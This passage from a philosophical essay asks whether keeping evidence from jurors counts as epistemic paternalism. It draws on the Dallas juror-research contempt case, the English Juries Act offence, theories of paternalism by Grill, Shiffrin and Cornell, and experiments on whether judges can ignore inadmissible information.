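Nance's account works best when excluding one piece of evidence leads a party to produce a better one. Dufraimont quotes the legal scholar Friedman's objection that excluding hearsay in the hope of getting live testimony "will often be a failed bluff". If the neighbour has moved abroad and won't come back, the rule may produce no live testimony, and the jurors hear less.

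Old Chief's case fits Nance's account surprisingly well, since the prosecutor turned down an admission that would have served as well as the record. But a prosecutor who offers an old assault to show that the defendant is a violent man usually isn't holding back better proof of the same point, so excluding the assault just leaves the jury without it. Dufraimont notes that Canadian courts explain this exclusion by the temptation, particularly for juries, to conclude that "a thief has stolen". She thinks no single principle explains all of evidence law, and that concern about jurors' mistakes can't plausibly explain the hearsay rule but does justify some other rules. Nance's account is therefore a good reason to drop hearsay from the list of possible examples of epistemic paternalism, but a much weaker reason to drop character evidence.

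The argument that the rules bind only lawyers also has a gap. A ban on manufacturing cigarettes binds only manufacturers, yet Dworkin counted it as paternalism toward smokers. If a government forbids publishers to print a book, readers can fairly say that it has interfered with them. Orders to lawyers may likewise interfere with jurors, especially if jurors have no other way to find things out. Another rule, which binds jurors directly, does close off the other ways.

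### The juror who looked it up

In July 2011 Theodora Dallas, a psychology lecturer, sat on a jury in the English town of Luton. The defendant, Barry Medlock, was one of three men accused of torturing a man and scarring him for life. The judge told the jurors not to go on the internet or do any research. He let them hear that Medlock had a conviction for a prolonged assault on a former partner, in which a younger man had played the major role. They did not hear that Medlock and the younger man had also been charged with rape, or that the younger man was convicted of it and Medlock was acquitted.

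That evening Dallas found a newspaper article about the earlier case, and the next day she told the other jurors about the rape allegation. Several objected immediately, and one went to a court usher "in a panic". The judge discharged the whole jury. At the retrial in October, the victim had to give evidence again, for an entire day, and the new jury convicted Medlock.

In *Attorney General v Dallas* (2012), the High Court tried Dallas for contempt of court. She said that she had looked up the word "grievous" because English was not her first language, then searched for "Luton" and "crime", and come across the article that way. The judges didn't believe that she had come across it by accident, and found that she had deliberately disobeyed an order. They sentenced her to six months in prison, and she served about three.

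Dallas also said that a newspaper is in the public domain and that the object of a trial is to discover the whole truth. Her argument has some force, because she had followed Goldman's stronger norm for individuals by gathering evidence that took almost no effort to find. The judges thought that she had harmed the trial before she told anyone else, because she had "armed herself" with information that might affect her own vote. Their reason was that both the defendant and the prosecution have a right not to face a verdict based on material known to any juror "but which was not in evidence at the trial". In an earlier case, about a juror who had chatted with a defendant on Facebook, the court had explained that each side must be able to answer whatever may influence the verdict.

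The jury's discussion shows why that matters. Dallas told the police she had made clear that the rape was someone else's crime. One juror remembered hearing that Medlock had not committed it himself, but another believed that his earlier case "had been a rape". Medlock's lawyer could have corrected this in a sentence if he had known that anyone had mentioned the earlier case.

Parliament later made such research a crime in its own right. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had complained in 2013 that the scope of the existing offence depended on each judge's wording. Since April 2015, under Section 20A of the Juries Act 1974, a juror commits an offence if, during the trial, she intentionally seeks information that she knows, or ought reasonably to know, is or may be relevant to the case. Searching the internet, visiting a place, conducting an experiment and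 asking someone else to find out all count. The ban covers information about the people involved in the trial and about the law. The maximum sentence is two years, and according to the Crown Prosecution Service, a conviction also bars a person from jury service for ten years.

Two exceptions to the ban suggest what it is for. Jurors may put questions to the judge, so Dallas could have asked what "grievous" meant, but she said she hadn't wanted to look a fool. Jurors may also look up information they need for reasons unconnected with the case. A doctor on the jury in a poisoning trial could look up the poison to treat a patient, although what she learned would affect her beliefs about the case as much as if she had looked it up out of curiosity. If the ban existed to protect jurors' beliefs, her reason for looking should hardly matter. This exception may only reflect jurors' need to carry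 on with their lives, but it fits a rule about how people do a job better than a rule about what is good for them to know.

Dallas took her case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost, but the court didn't decide whether jurors have any right to find things out for themselves. She complained that the High Court had changed the test for contempt during her case. In *Dallas v. the United Kingdom* (2016), the European court found no violation of the rule against punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. The judges thought any juror could have foreseen the risk to justice from bringing outside evidence into the jury room against a judge's order.

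Nance's account can't account for the ban, which binds jurors even when no lawyer is involved. The argument from public power can, but it doesn't show that jurors lose no freedom. Dallas was looking at an article that anyone else in Luton could read, and unlike the tax inspector, she didn't need her office to get access to it. She went to prison partly for reading it, so the ban interferes with inquiry in Ahlstrom-Vij's sense. Jurors may have no freedom to decide other people's cases as they please, but they have an ordinary freedom to read, and the court suspends part of it. An airline that forbids pilots to drink before a flight also restricts what they do in their free time, but the rule isn't paternalistic, because its purpose is to protect the passengers.

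### A summons and an oath

Unlike pilots, who chose their job and could be said to have accepted its rules, jurors haven't chosen to serve. The Law Commission's *Juror Contempt* explains that in England it is an offence to ignore a jury summons without reasonable cause, or to turn up unfit to serve through drink or drugs. Once selected, a juror swears or affirms that she will give a true verdict according to the evidence. Judges rely heavily on this promise, and in the Facebook case the court thought it "elementary" that a juror breaks it if she doesn't decide conscientiously on the trial evidence.

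If the oath were real consent, excluding evidence could not be paternalism, whatever its purpose. But the oath is poor evidence of consent, because the juror takes it after the state has threatened to punish her for staying away, has no say in its terms, and can't know what the judge will keep from her. She also can't simply resign if she comes to dislike the arrangement. The Strasbourg judgment describes an English case from the 1990s in which a trial judge held two jurors in contempt for refusing, for personal reasons, to reach a verdict. The Court of Appeal overturned the findings because the judge had not properly considered whether the jurors meant to disrupt the trial, but it still thought that a stubborn refusal to judge another person could sometimes amount to contempt.

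Many jurors would no doubt agree if asked. Dallas felt overwhelmed by the honour of serving, and most of her fellow jurors made clear that she should not have brought in outside facts. Their reaction suggests that they shared the court's aim, but people can go along with a rule backed by the threat of prison without having agreed to it in advance.

A juror who is compelled to serve therefore doesn't waive any claim she may have to see everything. Defenders of the argument from public power can reply that she had no such claim to waive. In their view, no juror ever had a right to decide a man's liberty by her own methods, and forcing her to serve doesn't create one. Courts also compel witnesses to attend, and a witness who comes unwillingly has no more right to lie than one who volunteers. The defendant didn't choose the juror either, and he has much more to lose than she does.

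This seems right about the verdict, but compulsion still matters for what the juror gives up at home. A volunteer could hardly complain that she can't look up the case for a few days, since she agreed to that when she took the job. Someone who serves under threat of punishment can ask the state to justify this loss, just as she can ask it to justify her lost wages. The state's answer is that other people need a fair trial, which justifies only the restrictions that a fair trial requires. It wouldn't justify a ban on everything that might confuse her, or one that lasted after the trial.

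### After the verdict

Section 20A stops applying when the judge discharges the jury. A juror can then read anything the judge excluded, including old convictions, withdrawn charges and newspaper gossip. Section 74 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 created a separate offence of disclosing what the jurors said to one another, but it does not limit what she may learn.

A time limit doesn't by itself rule out paternalism. A doctor might keep alarming news from a patient for his own good until after an operation, then tell him once the danger to him has passed. But a juror can misjudge an old rape charge as badly the day after the verdict as the day before. If the restriction were meant to protect her beliefs, there would be as much reason to keep it in place after the trial. Instead it lasts about as long as her power over the defendant, which shows that its purpose is mainly to control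 what she learns as an official.

Being able to read the excluded material later doesn't restore everything a juror lost. Suppose she votes to convict and then learns of a statement, excluded as hearsay, that makes her doubt the defendant's guilt. She can no longer change her vote, and she may resent having had to make a grave decision about someone with less information than the court had. Her complaint is more about responsibility than knowledge. The argument from public power doesn't fully answer it, because the vote she cast as an official stays on her conscience as a private person.

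The juror as an official and the juror as a private person share one memory, so during the trial the court can't keep an article from the first and let the second read it. It has to restrict both. This is what the High Court meant when it found that Dallas had already done harm before she spoke to anyone. If she could have read about Medlock at home and reliably kept it out of both her vote and the jury room, the court would have had no reason, on the grounds it gave, to object.

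## The case that it is paternalism all the same

Someone can accept that defendants gain most when a judge excludes evidence, and that jurors hold a public office, and still call the exclusion paternalism toward jurors. One defence of this label is that paternalists can also act for other people's sake, as long as the jurors' own good is among their aims. A more radical defence doesn't require any concern for the jurors' good, and defines an act as paternalistic when one person substitutes their judgment for another's.

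### Pritchard's resemblances

Pritchard calls keeping evidence from jurors paternalism because it resembles standard cases in three ways. Courts have an established practice of controlling what information reaches jurors, they do so without the jurors' consent, and they do it to promote epistemic goods that would otherwise suffer.

At the start of his paper, Pritchard roughly defines paternalistic practices as ones that limit people's liberty "in order to promote their best interests", which requires more than these resemblances. When he discusses the jury, he describes the purpose as promoting "certain epistemic goods" and no longer requires that the goods belong to the people whose liberty is limited. Without that requirement, the resemblances are not enough to show paternalism. A university that hid students' names from markers without asking the markers would share all three, but it would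 not be acting paternalistically toward them.

The philosopher Kalle Grill's encyclopedia article *Paternalism* (2012) distinguishes moral paternalism, which interferes with a person to improve that person's own virtue, from moralism, which interferes to protect morality in general. In Grill's example, some missionaries forced people to attend services to save their souls, but less benevolent ones may have wanted only to increase the glory of God. Similarly, a judge might exclude evidence so that the jurors will know the truth, or so that the trial will contain more truth and less error. The second aim is no more paternalistic toward jurors than the less benevolent missionaries' aim was toward their converts, and Pritchard's description fits both of the judge's aims equally well.

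### Restricting one person to benefit another

Bullock uses a definition that keeps the requirement Pritchard drops: the interference must aim to make "those interfered with" epistemically better off, though it may have other aims. She also distinguishes direct epistemic paternalism, which is meant to benefit the person interfered with, from indirect epistemic paternalism, which is meant to benefit someone else. A doctor who tells a patient something about his condition that he would rather not know is a direct case. In her example of an indirect case, a tutor tricks a student into expecting a surprise exam so that the student will say better-informed things in class and help her classmates with their assignments.

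A jury is like this student in that the court tries to improve what jurors believe so that other people will benefit. But the classmates gain knowledge, whereas a defendant gains a better chance of keeping his liberty. If excluding evidence is indirect *epistemic* paternalism, the beneficiaries must be members of the public, who learn what happened from an accurate verdict.

It is also doubtful that the tutor is being paternalistic toward anyone, rather than just using a student. The word "indirect" sounds natural here partly because it also names an older category. Jessica Begon's survey *Recent Work on: Paternalism* treats it as another name for what Dworkin called impure paternalism, and Dworkin's examples are much more convincing than Bullock's. They include banning cigarette manufacture to protect smokers, licensing laws that restrict practitioners to protect the patients who would have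 hired them, and the rule that a victim's consent is no defence to some crimes, which restricts aggressors to protect willing victims. In each case, the law protects people from something they would have chosen.

In impure paternalism, one person is restricted for another's good. Dworkin observed that the restricted person can at least reply that nobody is complaining about what he does. Jurors who misjudged Old Chief could not have said that, because defendants don't choose to be misjudged. Rule 404 also lets the accused offer evidence of his own good character and so risk a reply from the prosecutor, a choice that a paternalist would want to take away.

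Restricting one person to benefit another is not enough to count as paternalism, or laws against robbery would be paternalistic toward robbers. Grill explicitly says that preventing a robbery for the good of the victim is not impure paternalism. Anyone who wants to extend that category from cigarette makers to jurors therefore has to explain how the jurors' position differs from the robber's.

One possible explanation is that a robber gets what he wants by harming his victim, whereas a juror who convicts an innocent man fails at what she was trying to do. By excluding evidence that would have misled her, the court helps her succeed. This distinguishes jurors from robbers, but not from motorists. A driver in fog doesn't want to hit anyone either, and a speed limit protects pedestrians if she misjudges how quickly she can stop, yet we don't usually call that paternalism toward the driver. We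 might if the legislature also wanted to spare her the horror of having killed a child, but then it would be acting partly for her own good, and we wouldn't need a category of indirect paternalism to describe it.

### One rule, several reasons

The defence therefore depends on whether judges act partly for jurors' sake. Bullock counts the jury as a mixed case, and says it would be unmixed if the court cared only about improving jurors' beliefs. Jackson asks how much concern for jurors a mixed case needs to count as epistemic paternalism. Grill argues in *The Normative Core of Paternalism* that the difficulty comes from applying the word "paternalism" to actions at all.

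Grill considers several ways of deciding when an action done for mixed reasons is paternalistic. If the person's own good must be the *only* reason, then an action with any further reason, however trivial, isn't paternalistic. If it must be the *main* reason, the test leaves out some important cases. Suppose a judge excludes an old conviction mainly out of concern for the defendant, but that concern outweighs the loss of relevant evidence only when combined with concern for the jurors. An opponent of paternalism would want to object to this exclusion, but it isn't paternalistic by this test.

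Under the same test, someone who rejected paternalistic actions would also have to reject some justified rulings. For example, the judge might exclude the conviction mainly for the jurors' sake, even though the danger to the defendant is reason enough to exclude it.

Treating paternalism as a matter of degree does not help either. If we object to an interference according to what share of its support is paternalistic, we must object more to one backed by strong paternalistic reasons and strong reasons of preventing harm to others than to one backed by weak reasons of preventing harm to others and even weaker paternalistic ones. Grill finds this an unreasonable way to treat harm to others.

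His solution is to treat paternalism as a property of an action paired with a reason. The pairing is paternalistic if the action interferes with a person and the reason refers to that person's good. His example is a man who seizes a smoker's cigarettes out of concern for the smoker's health. An onlooker who opposes paternalism rejects this reason for seizing them. But she knows that the smoker was about to smoke in a confined space with someone else, perhaps his child. She can approve of the seizure for that other person's sake while still rejecting the smoker's health as a reason for it.

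The same rule of evidence can likewise be paternalistic when paired with one reason and not when paired with another. Here are some reasons for keeping an old conviction from jurors:

| Reason for the exclusion | Whose good it concerns | Is the pairing paternalistic toward jurors? |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant might lose his liberty on an improper basis | The defendant's | No |
| People need to be able to rely on verdicts | The public's | No |
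| A juror might come to believe something false | The juror's | Yes, and epistemically so |
| A juror might break her oath by punishing a bad character | The juror's | Yes, but not epistemically |
| A juror might have a part in convicting an innocent man | The juror's | Yes, but not epistemically |

In *Paternalism by and towards Groups* (2018), Grill notes that members of a group may do something together for different reasons, which makes it harder to say whether what they did was paternalistic. One drafter of a rule of evidence may have wanted to spare jurors from error, another to protect defendants, and a trial judge who applies it may mostly want to avoid reversal on appeal. On Grill's account, we can examine each reason separately, so we don't need to find a single reason for a rule that many people made.

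### What jurors stand to gain

The last three rows of the table depend on jurors having something of their own to gain. The most obvious gain is a true belief about the case, which matters to the many jurors who want to get the answer right.

A second possible gain for jurors is doing their duty well. Withholding a defendant's record from a juror who would punish a bad man on an unproven charge stops that juror from doing wrong. In his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin uses the term "moral paternalism" for interference that aims at a person's moral welfare, and this case might qualify. But the benefit is modest, because the exclusion improves the juror's conduct without improving his character, and he remains just as ready to punish people for their past.

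The largest benefit to jurors may be that they avoid taking part in a wrongful conviction. A juror who learns years later that she helped to imprison an innocent man has suffered too, though far less than he has. So even a judge who cares nothing about jurors' beliefs has a reason to exclude evidence for the jurors' own good.

To see how strong that reason is by itself, suppose that a governor has already signed a pardon, so the defendant will go free with his name cleared whatever the jury decides. The judge knows this but the jurors don't. She still seems to have some reason, out of ordinary kindness, to keep misleading evidence from them, so that none of them has to remember voting to convict an innocent man. But it is hard to imagine a legal system writing rules of evidence for this purpose.

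Exclusion can also burden a juror's conscience, since it sometimes leads juries to acquit guilty people who go on to hurt someone. A judge concerned with jurors' peace of mind would have to weigh that regret against the regret exclusion prevents, and might often do better to let the evidence in. In any case, sparing jurors regret about what they did could count as ordinary paternalism, but not as epistemic paternalism, because it doesn't aim to improve what they believe.

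Grill's account therefore lets Goldman's defenders say that excluding evidence involves some epistemic paternalism, provided that someone excludes it partly to improve jurors' beliefs for the jurors' own sake, but they can't conclude that it involves much. Grill says that laws against theft and assault typically involve little or no paternalism, because reasons concerning the offender's own interests may be relevant but are negligible beside everyone else's interest in not being robbed or assaulted. Jurors' interest in true beliefs matters more than a thief's interest in being stopped, but it is still small compared with a defendant's interest in not going to prison for something he didn't do.

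Goldman also meant his example to show that epistemic paternalism is sometimes justified, but Grill's account undermines that use of it. The onlooker could approve of seizing the cigarettes without accepting the smoker's health as a reason to seize them. Similarly, someone who thinks jurors' own good is never a reason to withhold evidence can still approve of every exclusion that protects a defendant.

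Proving this person wrong would take a case in which everyone else's interests were too weak to justify withholding the evidence, and withholding it was justified only when the jurors' own good was also counted. Grill discusses a proposal by Peter de Marneffe that comes close to making this the definition of a paternalistic action: the action would be fully justified if paternalistic reasons counted in its favour, and would not be if they didn't. The exclusion of Old Chief's record doesn't meet that standard, because protecting him was reason enough. A closer case is a trial in which the evidence is so weak that the defendant will go free whatever the jurors hear, since excluding evidence there mainly affects what the jurors believe.

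If a judge excluded evidence for jurors' own good, that would be what Bullock calls hard epistemic paternalism. Soft epistemic paternalism concerns people judged incapable of making decisions about their inquiry, and she suggests that educating children may be an example. But jurors are adults whom the state trusts to decide whether someone goes to prison.

Dworkin's entry uses "soft paternalism" in a slightly different sense, but exclusion is hard in this sense too. He illustrates it with Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist may stop the man to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go on if he knows and still wants to cross. A juror who is about to overrate a conviction doesn't know that she is making a mistake, so a soft paternalist could warn jurors that people tend to overrate old convictions. But he would then have to let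 them decide whether to hear about this one, and exclusion doesn't give them that choice.

### Taking over someone's judgment

A juror might well find it insulting that the court trusts her with a man's liberty but not with a sheet of paper about his past. This is the starting point for the more radical defence, on which it doesn't matter whether anyone was trying to do jurors good. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed an account of paternalism in 2000 that makes this defence possible. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, quotes her four conditions, which come to this:

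- The act aims to have, or to avoid having, an effect on another person or on her sphere of legitimate agency.
- It puts the actor's judgment or agency in place of hers.
- It concerns her own interests *or* matters that legitimately lie within her control.
- The actor does it because he thinks his own judgment or agency is, or is likely to be, better than hers in some respect.

Because of the "or" in the third condition, paternalists need not aim at the other person's good. Begon describes two of Shiffrin's examples. A park ranger stops someone from attempting a difficult climb because the climber's spouse would be heartbroken if it went wrong. At a conference, an audience member who believes he can put a question more eloquently interrupts the person asking it and asks it himself. Neither is trying to benefit the person he interferes with. Shiffrin thinks both treat that person as unable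 to manage her own affairs, and that this disrespect is what distinguishes paternalism.

Keeping an old conviction from jurors clearly meets the first condition, because the judge does it to affect how they reason. It meets the second only in part. The judge doesn't tell the jurors whether the defendant is guilty, and may even think the conviction deserves a little weight, but she decides for them whether to consider it at all. Grill argues that anyone who defines interference as substituting one's judgment for another's must include partial substitutions like this, since paternalists often leave people some choices.

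The fourth condition is also fairly easy to meet if the judge expects jurors to overrate the conviction. Whether the law is really based on such distrust is a question for legal practice and experiments. The judge might suspect that she too would overrate the conviction if she had to decide the case, and still believe that she is better placed than the jurors to decide what they should hear.

The third condition is the hard one. Jurors legitimately control the verdict, or at least their own votes, and their job is to weigh evidence. Someone who calls the practice paternalism can argue that a judge who keeps out relevant evidence because jurors would weigh it badly is doing part of that job for them. But the law that gives jurors the verdict also lets the judge decide what evidence they may use. The interrupted questioner had the floor, and the person who took over had no authority to do so.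 If the session chair had stopped her after two minutes under the conference's rules, she might have been annoyed, but the chair would not have taken over anything that was hers.

One could reply that a judge with authority over the evidence could still be interfering in the jurors' affairs by withholding it. Begon discusses an objection to Shiffrin by the philosopher Jonathan Quong, who imagines refusing to lend a friend £50 for fear that he will spend it on heroin. Quong argues that the refusal is obviously paternalistic, but that Shiffrin's account can't classify it that way because the money is Quong's. Begon answers that the refusal aims to influence something that does belong to the friend, such as control over what he does to his body. Similarly, a judge who has the authority to withhold evidence may, in doing so, be trying to influence something that belongs to the jurors, namely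 what they believe.

This is the best argument for applying Shiffrin's account to jurors, because people's opinions are normally their own affair. But it works only if the judge aims at the juror's opinion as something that belongs to her. Quong has a reason to refuse only because he cares what happens to his friend's body. A judge usually cares what a juror privately thinks of the defendant only because that opinion will determine her vote, and once she has voted, the juror may think what she likes.

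The park ranger seems most like a judge because he is concerned for a third party, but he differs in the same way. The climber's spouse has a stake in the climb, but whether to risk death is still mainly the climber's decision. The defendant has a much greater stake in the verdict, since the trial is about his guilt and liberty, and the juror has no comparable claim to decide these as part of her own life.

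The ban on private research is a better candidate on this point, because it reaches into jurors' homes and stops them from reading what anyone else may read. But the ban hardly depends on distrust of jurors' judgment. The High Court punished Theodora Dallas for deliberately disobeying the trial judge's order. It saw harm in the risk that her vote might rest on material that was not in evidence, which would have been a problem however sensibly she had weighed it. Neither the ban nor the exclusion of old convictions clearly meets both of Shiffrin's last two conditions, because the ban has little to do with distrust, and the exclusion, though based partly on distrust, concerns a public task rather than something that is a juror's own.

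Begon reports that few philosophers share Shiffrin's view of the ranger and the conference, and several later accounts bring back the requirement Shiffrin dropped, that the paternalist act for the person's good. Quong defines paternalism as trying to improve someone's welfare or interests because of a negative judgment about that person's ability to advance them. *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* follows Shiffrin in requiring that the paternalist take over, out of distrust, a matter within someone's legitimate agency, but adds concern for that person's good. On both definitions, the jury case again depends on whether judges exclude evidence for jurors' sake. Fox (2019) goes further and argues that defining paternalism by an insulting negative judgment leads to odd results.

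### What exclusion implies about jurors

Cornell agrees with Shiffrin that paternalism is insulting, but thinks the insult lies in what an act expresses, whatever its motive. One of his reasons is that people can be paternalistic by accident. His example is a father who gives his adult daughter a business suit, sincerely expecting her to like it, though she has no wish to work in an office. Another is that laws often have no single motive. Legislators may vote for a helmet law to save riders' lives, to reduce health costs, to please their constituents, or because a helmet manufacturer made a generous donation. The rules of evidence also have many makers, so an account that doesn't require identifying their motives is attractive.

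Cornell defines an act as paternalistic toward someone if it gives her some benefit, not necessarily a net one, and implies that the actor knows better than she does what will benefit her. Keeping evidence from jurors doesn't fit this definition well. It may imply that the judge knows better than they do how to reach a sound verdict about somebody else, but that doesn't concern what will benefit the jurors. In a footnote, Cornell offers an alternative for those who agree with Shiffrin that control matters more than benefit, which requires that the act interfere with the person's control and imply that the actor knows better about the matter at issue. Only this alternative could cover jurors, and it raises the same question about what they control.

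Cornell's account bears on the argument about defendants, because he thinks that what an act expresses depends partly on what justifications are available for it. When a government introduces daylight saving time, it can tell any citizen that it doesn't doubt her judgment, because she couldn't have moved everyone's working hours by herself. Some exclusions have a similarly respectful justification. A court can tell jurors that it would keep an absent neighbour's story from them however wise they were, because they can't watch a lawyer cross-examine someone who isn't there.

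It is harder to give an equally respectful reason for excluding character evidence. The court might tell jurors that it worries about their mistakes only because a defendant would suffer for them. Cornell considers a similar defence of helmet laws, that careless riders cost the public money. He thinks this defence still suggests that riders make bad choices, and is actually "quite a bit more abrasive". So although protecting defendants counts strongly against calling exclusion paternalistic on most definitions, it doesn't remove the insult on Cornell's. A court would do better to say that no one should have to answer for his whole past each time he is charged with something new. That reason implies nothing about jurors, although it isn't the only one the drafters of the rules gave.

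Even if excluding evidence suggests that jurors have a weakness, they may have little to complain about. Cornell argues that we should be humble enough to accept some criticism of our judgment. If his wife sometimes makes him eat healthier food, he needn't object that he knows best. He thinks paternalism becomes objectionable when it implies that the other person's judgment is inferior in general, and that it is more likely to offend when it singles out a group, especially a disadvantaged one. A court that withholds one old conviction and then leaves the verdict to the jury expresses limited doubt about jurors but also a great deal of confidence in them. It also applies the same rules to every juror.

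On Cornell's account, then, exclusion might be a mild and acceptable form of paternalism. That would give Goldman's defenders an example of permissible paternalism, but not one that supports Goldman's reason for permitting it. Goldman approved of withholding evidence because it leaves people with truer beliefs, whereas Cornell would accept it because the slight to jurors is small, and the slight could be just as small if their beliefs did not improve at all.

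### Checks on officials

One could object that if paternalism need not aim at the other person's own good, every check on an official becomes paternalistic. In Old Chief's case, the trial judge let the prosecutor refuse Old Chief's concession and show the jury the record. The Supreme Court replaced that decision with its own because it thought the judge was wrong, and Old Chief was the main beneficiary. If keeping the record from jurors is paternalism toward them, reversing the judge looks like paternalism toward the judge, which is absurd.

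Shiffrin's third condition provides an answer. A trial judge has discretion over such evidence only within limits, and the Supreme Court held that this judge had exceeded them, so the ruling was not within the judge's legitimate control. Similarly, a club treasurer who needs a second signature on every cheque can't complain that the other signatory is taking over her affairs, because she never had the right to spend the club's money alone. As long as officials control their work only on the terms of their office, Shiffrin's account doesn't make every check on them paternalistic.

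This answer also deprives Goldman's defenders of their jury example. If a judge's legitimate control ends where the law of evidence says it does, so does a juror's. Jurors have authority to reach a verdict on the evidence the court admits, but not to decide what it should admit. To keep the example, Goldman's defenders would have to say that jurors control more of their task than the law gives them, and explain why the same is not true of trial judges and treasurers. Begon notes that Shiffrin's account doesn't say how to determine what falls within a person's authority, and Grill's article calls the problem "largely an unsolved puzzle".

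A defender of the view that excluding evidence is paternalistic might argue that courts treat jurors differently from judges. The Supreme Court openly told the trial judge what was wrong with the ruling, whereas a judge who excludes evidence acts before jurors can form a view of it, usually without their knowledge. Begon describes a case from the philosopher Daniel Groll in which a doctor, worried that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery, operates before she wakes up. This is paternalistic even if she would have agreed, because the doctor didn't trust her to make the decision. A judge who excludes evidence likewise gives jurors no chance to decide.

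But the patient's complaint is so strong because the decision was about her own body. When a decision isn't about people's own affairs in that way, making it before they can form a view is often just a sensible way to organise their work. Suppose a police force doesn't tell the officer who runs an identity parade which person is the suspect, because she might unintentionally steer the witness. The force withholds relevant information from her, gives her no say and doubts that she could put the information out of her mind, all to protect suspects from mistaken identification. She may resent the doubt, as jurors may resent a similar doubt about themselves, but an institution can give people that grievance without acting for their own good or taking over their own affairs.

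## What legal practice and jury experiments show about whom the rules protect

Whether the rules of evidence rest on distrust of jurors is partly an empirical question, and one way to test it is to look at bench trials, where a judge decides the facts without a jury. If the rules existed only because lay people reason badly, we would expect them not to apply there.

### When a judge decides alone

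Rule 1101 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies the rules to civil and criminal cases in the federal district courts and makes no general exception for bench trials. But *Binding Hercules* (Wittlin, 2023) and *Rethinking Evidentiary Rules in an Age of Bench Trials* (Wang) both observe that judges apply the rules less strictly in bench trials than in jury trials. Some judges admit doubtful evidence "for what it is worth".

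When a judge sits without a jury, courts relax the exclusion rules most for evidence that might cause unfair prejudice. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (Steiner-Dillon, 2019) describes *Schultz v. Butcher* (1994), a case about a boating accident. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, had refused to consider evidence that a defendant had been drinking, finding it unduly prejudicial. The appeals court threw out the judgment, relying on an earlier court's reasoning that a judge who can recognise improper inferences well enough to weigh their danger "can also exclude those improper inferences from his mind".

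Some other rules of evidence still apply when there is no jury. In 1988 a federal appeals court found that a trial judge was wrong to admit hearsay on the ground that bench trials allow it. In 2020 another suggested that Rule 403, the rule on unfair prejudice, doesn't apply without a jury, but held that the rule on the reliability of expert witnesses does. This pattern partly supports Goldman's defenders. Courts evidently see Rule 403 as a guard against the weaknesses of lay people, but they are less ready to see the hearsay rule that way.

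Some of judges' laxity about the rules has explanations that don't disparage jurors. A judge can't decide whether to exclude a document without learning what it says. Wittlin reports the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin's suggestion that judges relax the rules because they realise they can't forget what they have learned. Judges also give reasons for their findings, which an appeals court can check, whereas juries don't. But in many of the decisions Steiner-Dillon collects, judges openly rely on the idea that they think more clearly than jurors.

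Even so, the way courts treat judges doesn't fit the idea that all these rules exist to correct mistakes in weighing evidence. If the only problem with character evidence were that jurors give it too much weight, a judge who could weigh it properly ought to use it. Courts take this view of evidence that only Rule 403 would keep out, such as the boater's drinking, but they presume that judges ignore character evidence. In *Jemison v. Simmons* (2013), a prisoner complained that a judge had heard about his disciplinary record. The appeals court thought the evidence had a legitimate purpose, but added that judges routinely hear inadmissible evidence and are presumed to ignore it when they decide. If courts trust a judge to weigh evidence but still require her to disregard it, they must have some reason other than her own accuracy.

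The presumption is also about decisions. An appeals court presumes that the judge "rested his verdict only on the admissible evidence", whatever else he believes. Even if he is certain that the prisoner is a brute, no one has grounds for appeal as long as that opinion played no part in the verdict.

In *United States v. Caudle* (1995), the Ninth Circuit said that jurors who learn of an old conviction may decide that the defendant is safer in prison "even if they are not sure he committed the crime charged". That would harm the defendant even if the conviction didn't change what jurors believed about his guilt.

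### Are judges any better?

Schauer (2006), in *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law*, challenged the double standard. Wittlin quotes his suggestion that "judges are often afflicted with the kinds of cognitive failings that juries are". If so, many of the reasons for binding jurors would also apply to judges, and the rules would still rest on distrust, but of people in general rather than lay people in particular.

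The rules may also be worth keeping in bench trials for reasons unrelated to the fact-finder's mind. A blog post on Schauer's article, *Is Evidence Law Just for Juries* (2007), points out that parties who can't use hearsay or past acts will look harder for direct evidence. If so, the ban on character evidence fits Nance's account of the rules as discipline for lawyers better than it first seemed to. A prosecutor who can't argue that a violent man was probably violent again has more reason to find someone who saw the new assault.

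Steiner-Dillon calls the belief that judges reason more competently and objectively than lay people "epistemic exceptionalism", and finds it exaggerated. Judges do better at some tasks, but they share many of the same biases, and generalist judges have little advantage with complex evidence outside the law. Wittlin describes a study in which judges gave character evidence less weight than lay people did, but were just as prone to explain someone's behaviour by personality when the situation explained it better. A reply to Schauer, *On the Supposed Expertise of Judges in Evaluating Evidence*, points out that all such conclusions call for caution because few studies examine how judges reason and even fewer compare them with jurors.

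The most detailed evidence comes from experiments on 265 sitting judges at five training conferences. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, gave the judges short written cases to decide. Some judges received a version with information they were legally required to ignore, and others received the same case without it. If judges can ignore inadmissible information, the two groups should decide alike.

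| Information the judges should have ignored | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| An injured plaintiff's offer to settle for $175,000 | Average award $1,396,000 | Average award $612,000 |
| The same plaintiff's demand for $10 million to settle | Average award $808,000 | Average award $2,210,000 |
| A privileged tape that undermined the plaintiff's claim | 56% found for the plaintiff | 29% found for the plaintiff |
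| An alleged rape victim's sexual history | 49% convicted | 20% convicted |
| An injured plaintiff's old convictions for fraud | Average award $778,000 | Average award $685,000 |
| What a drug offender revealed under a promise that prosecutors wouldn't use it against him | Average sentence 78 months | Average sentence 86 months |

In the last four rows, the right-hand column includes only judges who had themselves ruled the information inadmissible, yet it still seems to have affected them. The judges did ignore a confession that the police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had turned up when deciding whether there had been good enough grounds for it. Real trials have far more detail and may give judges more motive to be careful, so the effects could be smaller in court.

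These results support Schauer on whether judges can ignore what they know, but they don't show that judges or jurors form less accurate beliefs when they know more. For example, the plaintiff on the privileged tape was suing for a producer's credit on a film, and he told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for it. A judge who heard this and ruled against him probably had a more accurate view of the case than one who ruled for him without hearing it. The law still counts the first judge's decision as a failure, because the privilege is meant to let clients talk to their lawyers.

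The fraud convictions are a better test, because Wistrich and colleagues class the rule against using such old convictions as one meant to make fact-finding more accurate. Judges who excluded the convictions awarded only 12 percent less than judges who never heard of them, and the difference was only marginally significant. It is also not obvious that this reduction was too large. The plaintiff had swindled elderly people out of their life savings, so someone trying to get the figure right might reasonably trust his account of his own pain a little less.

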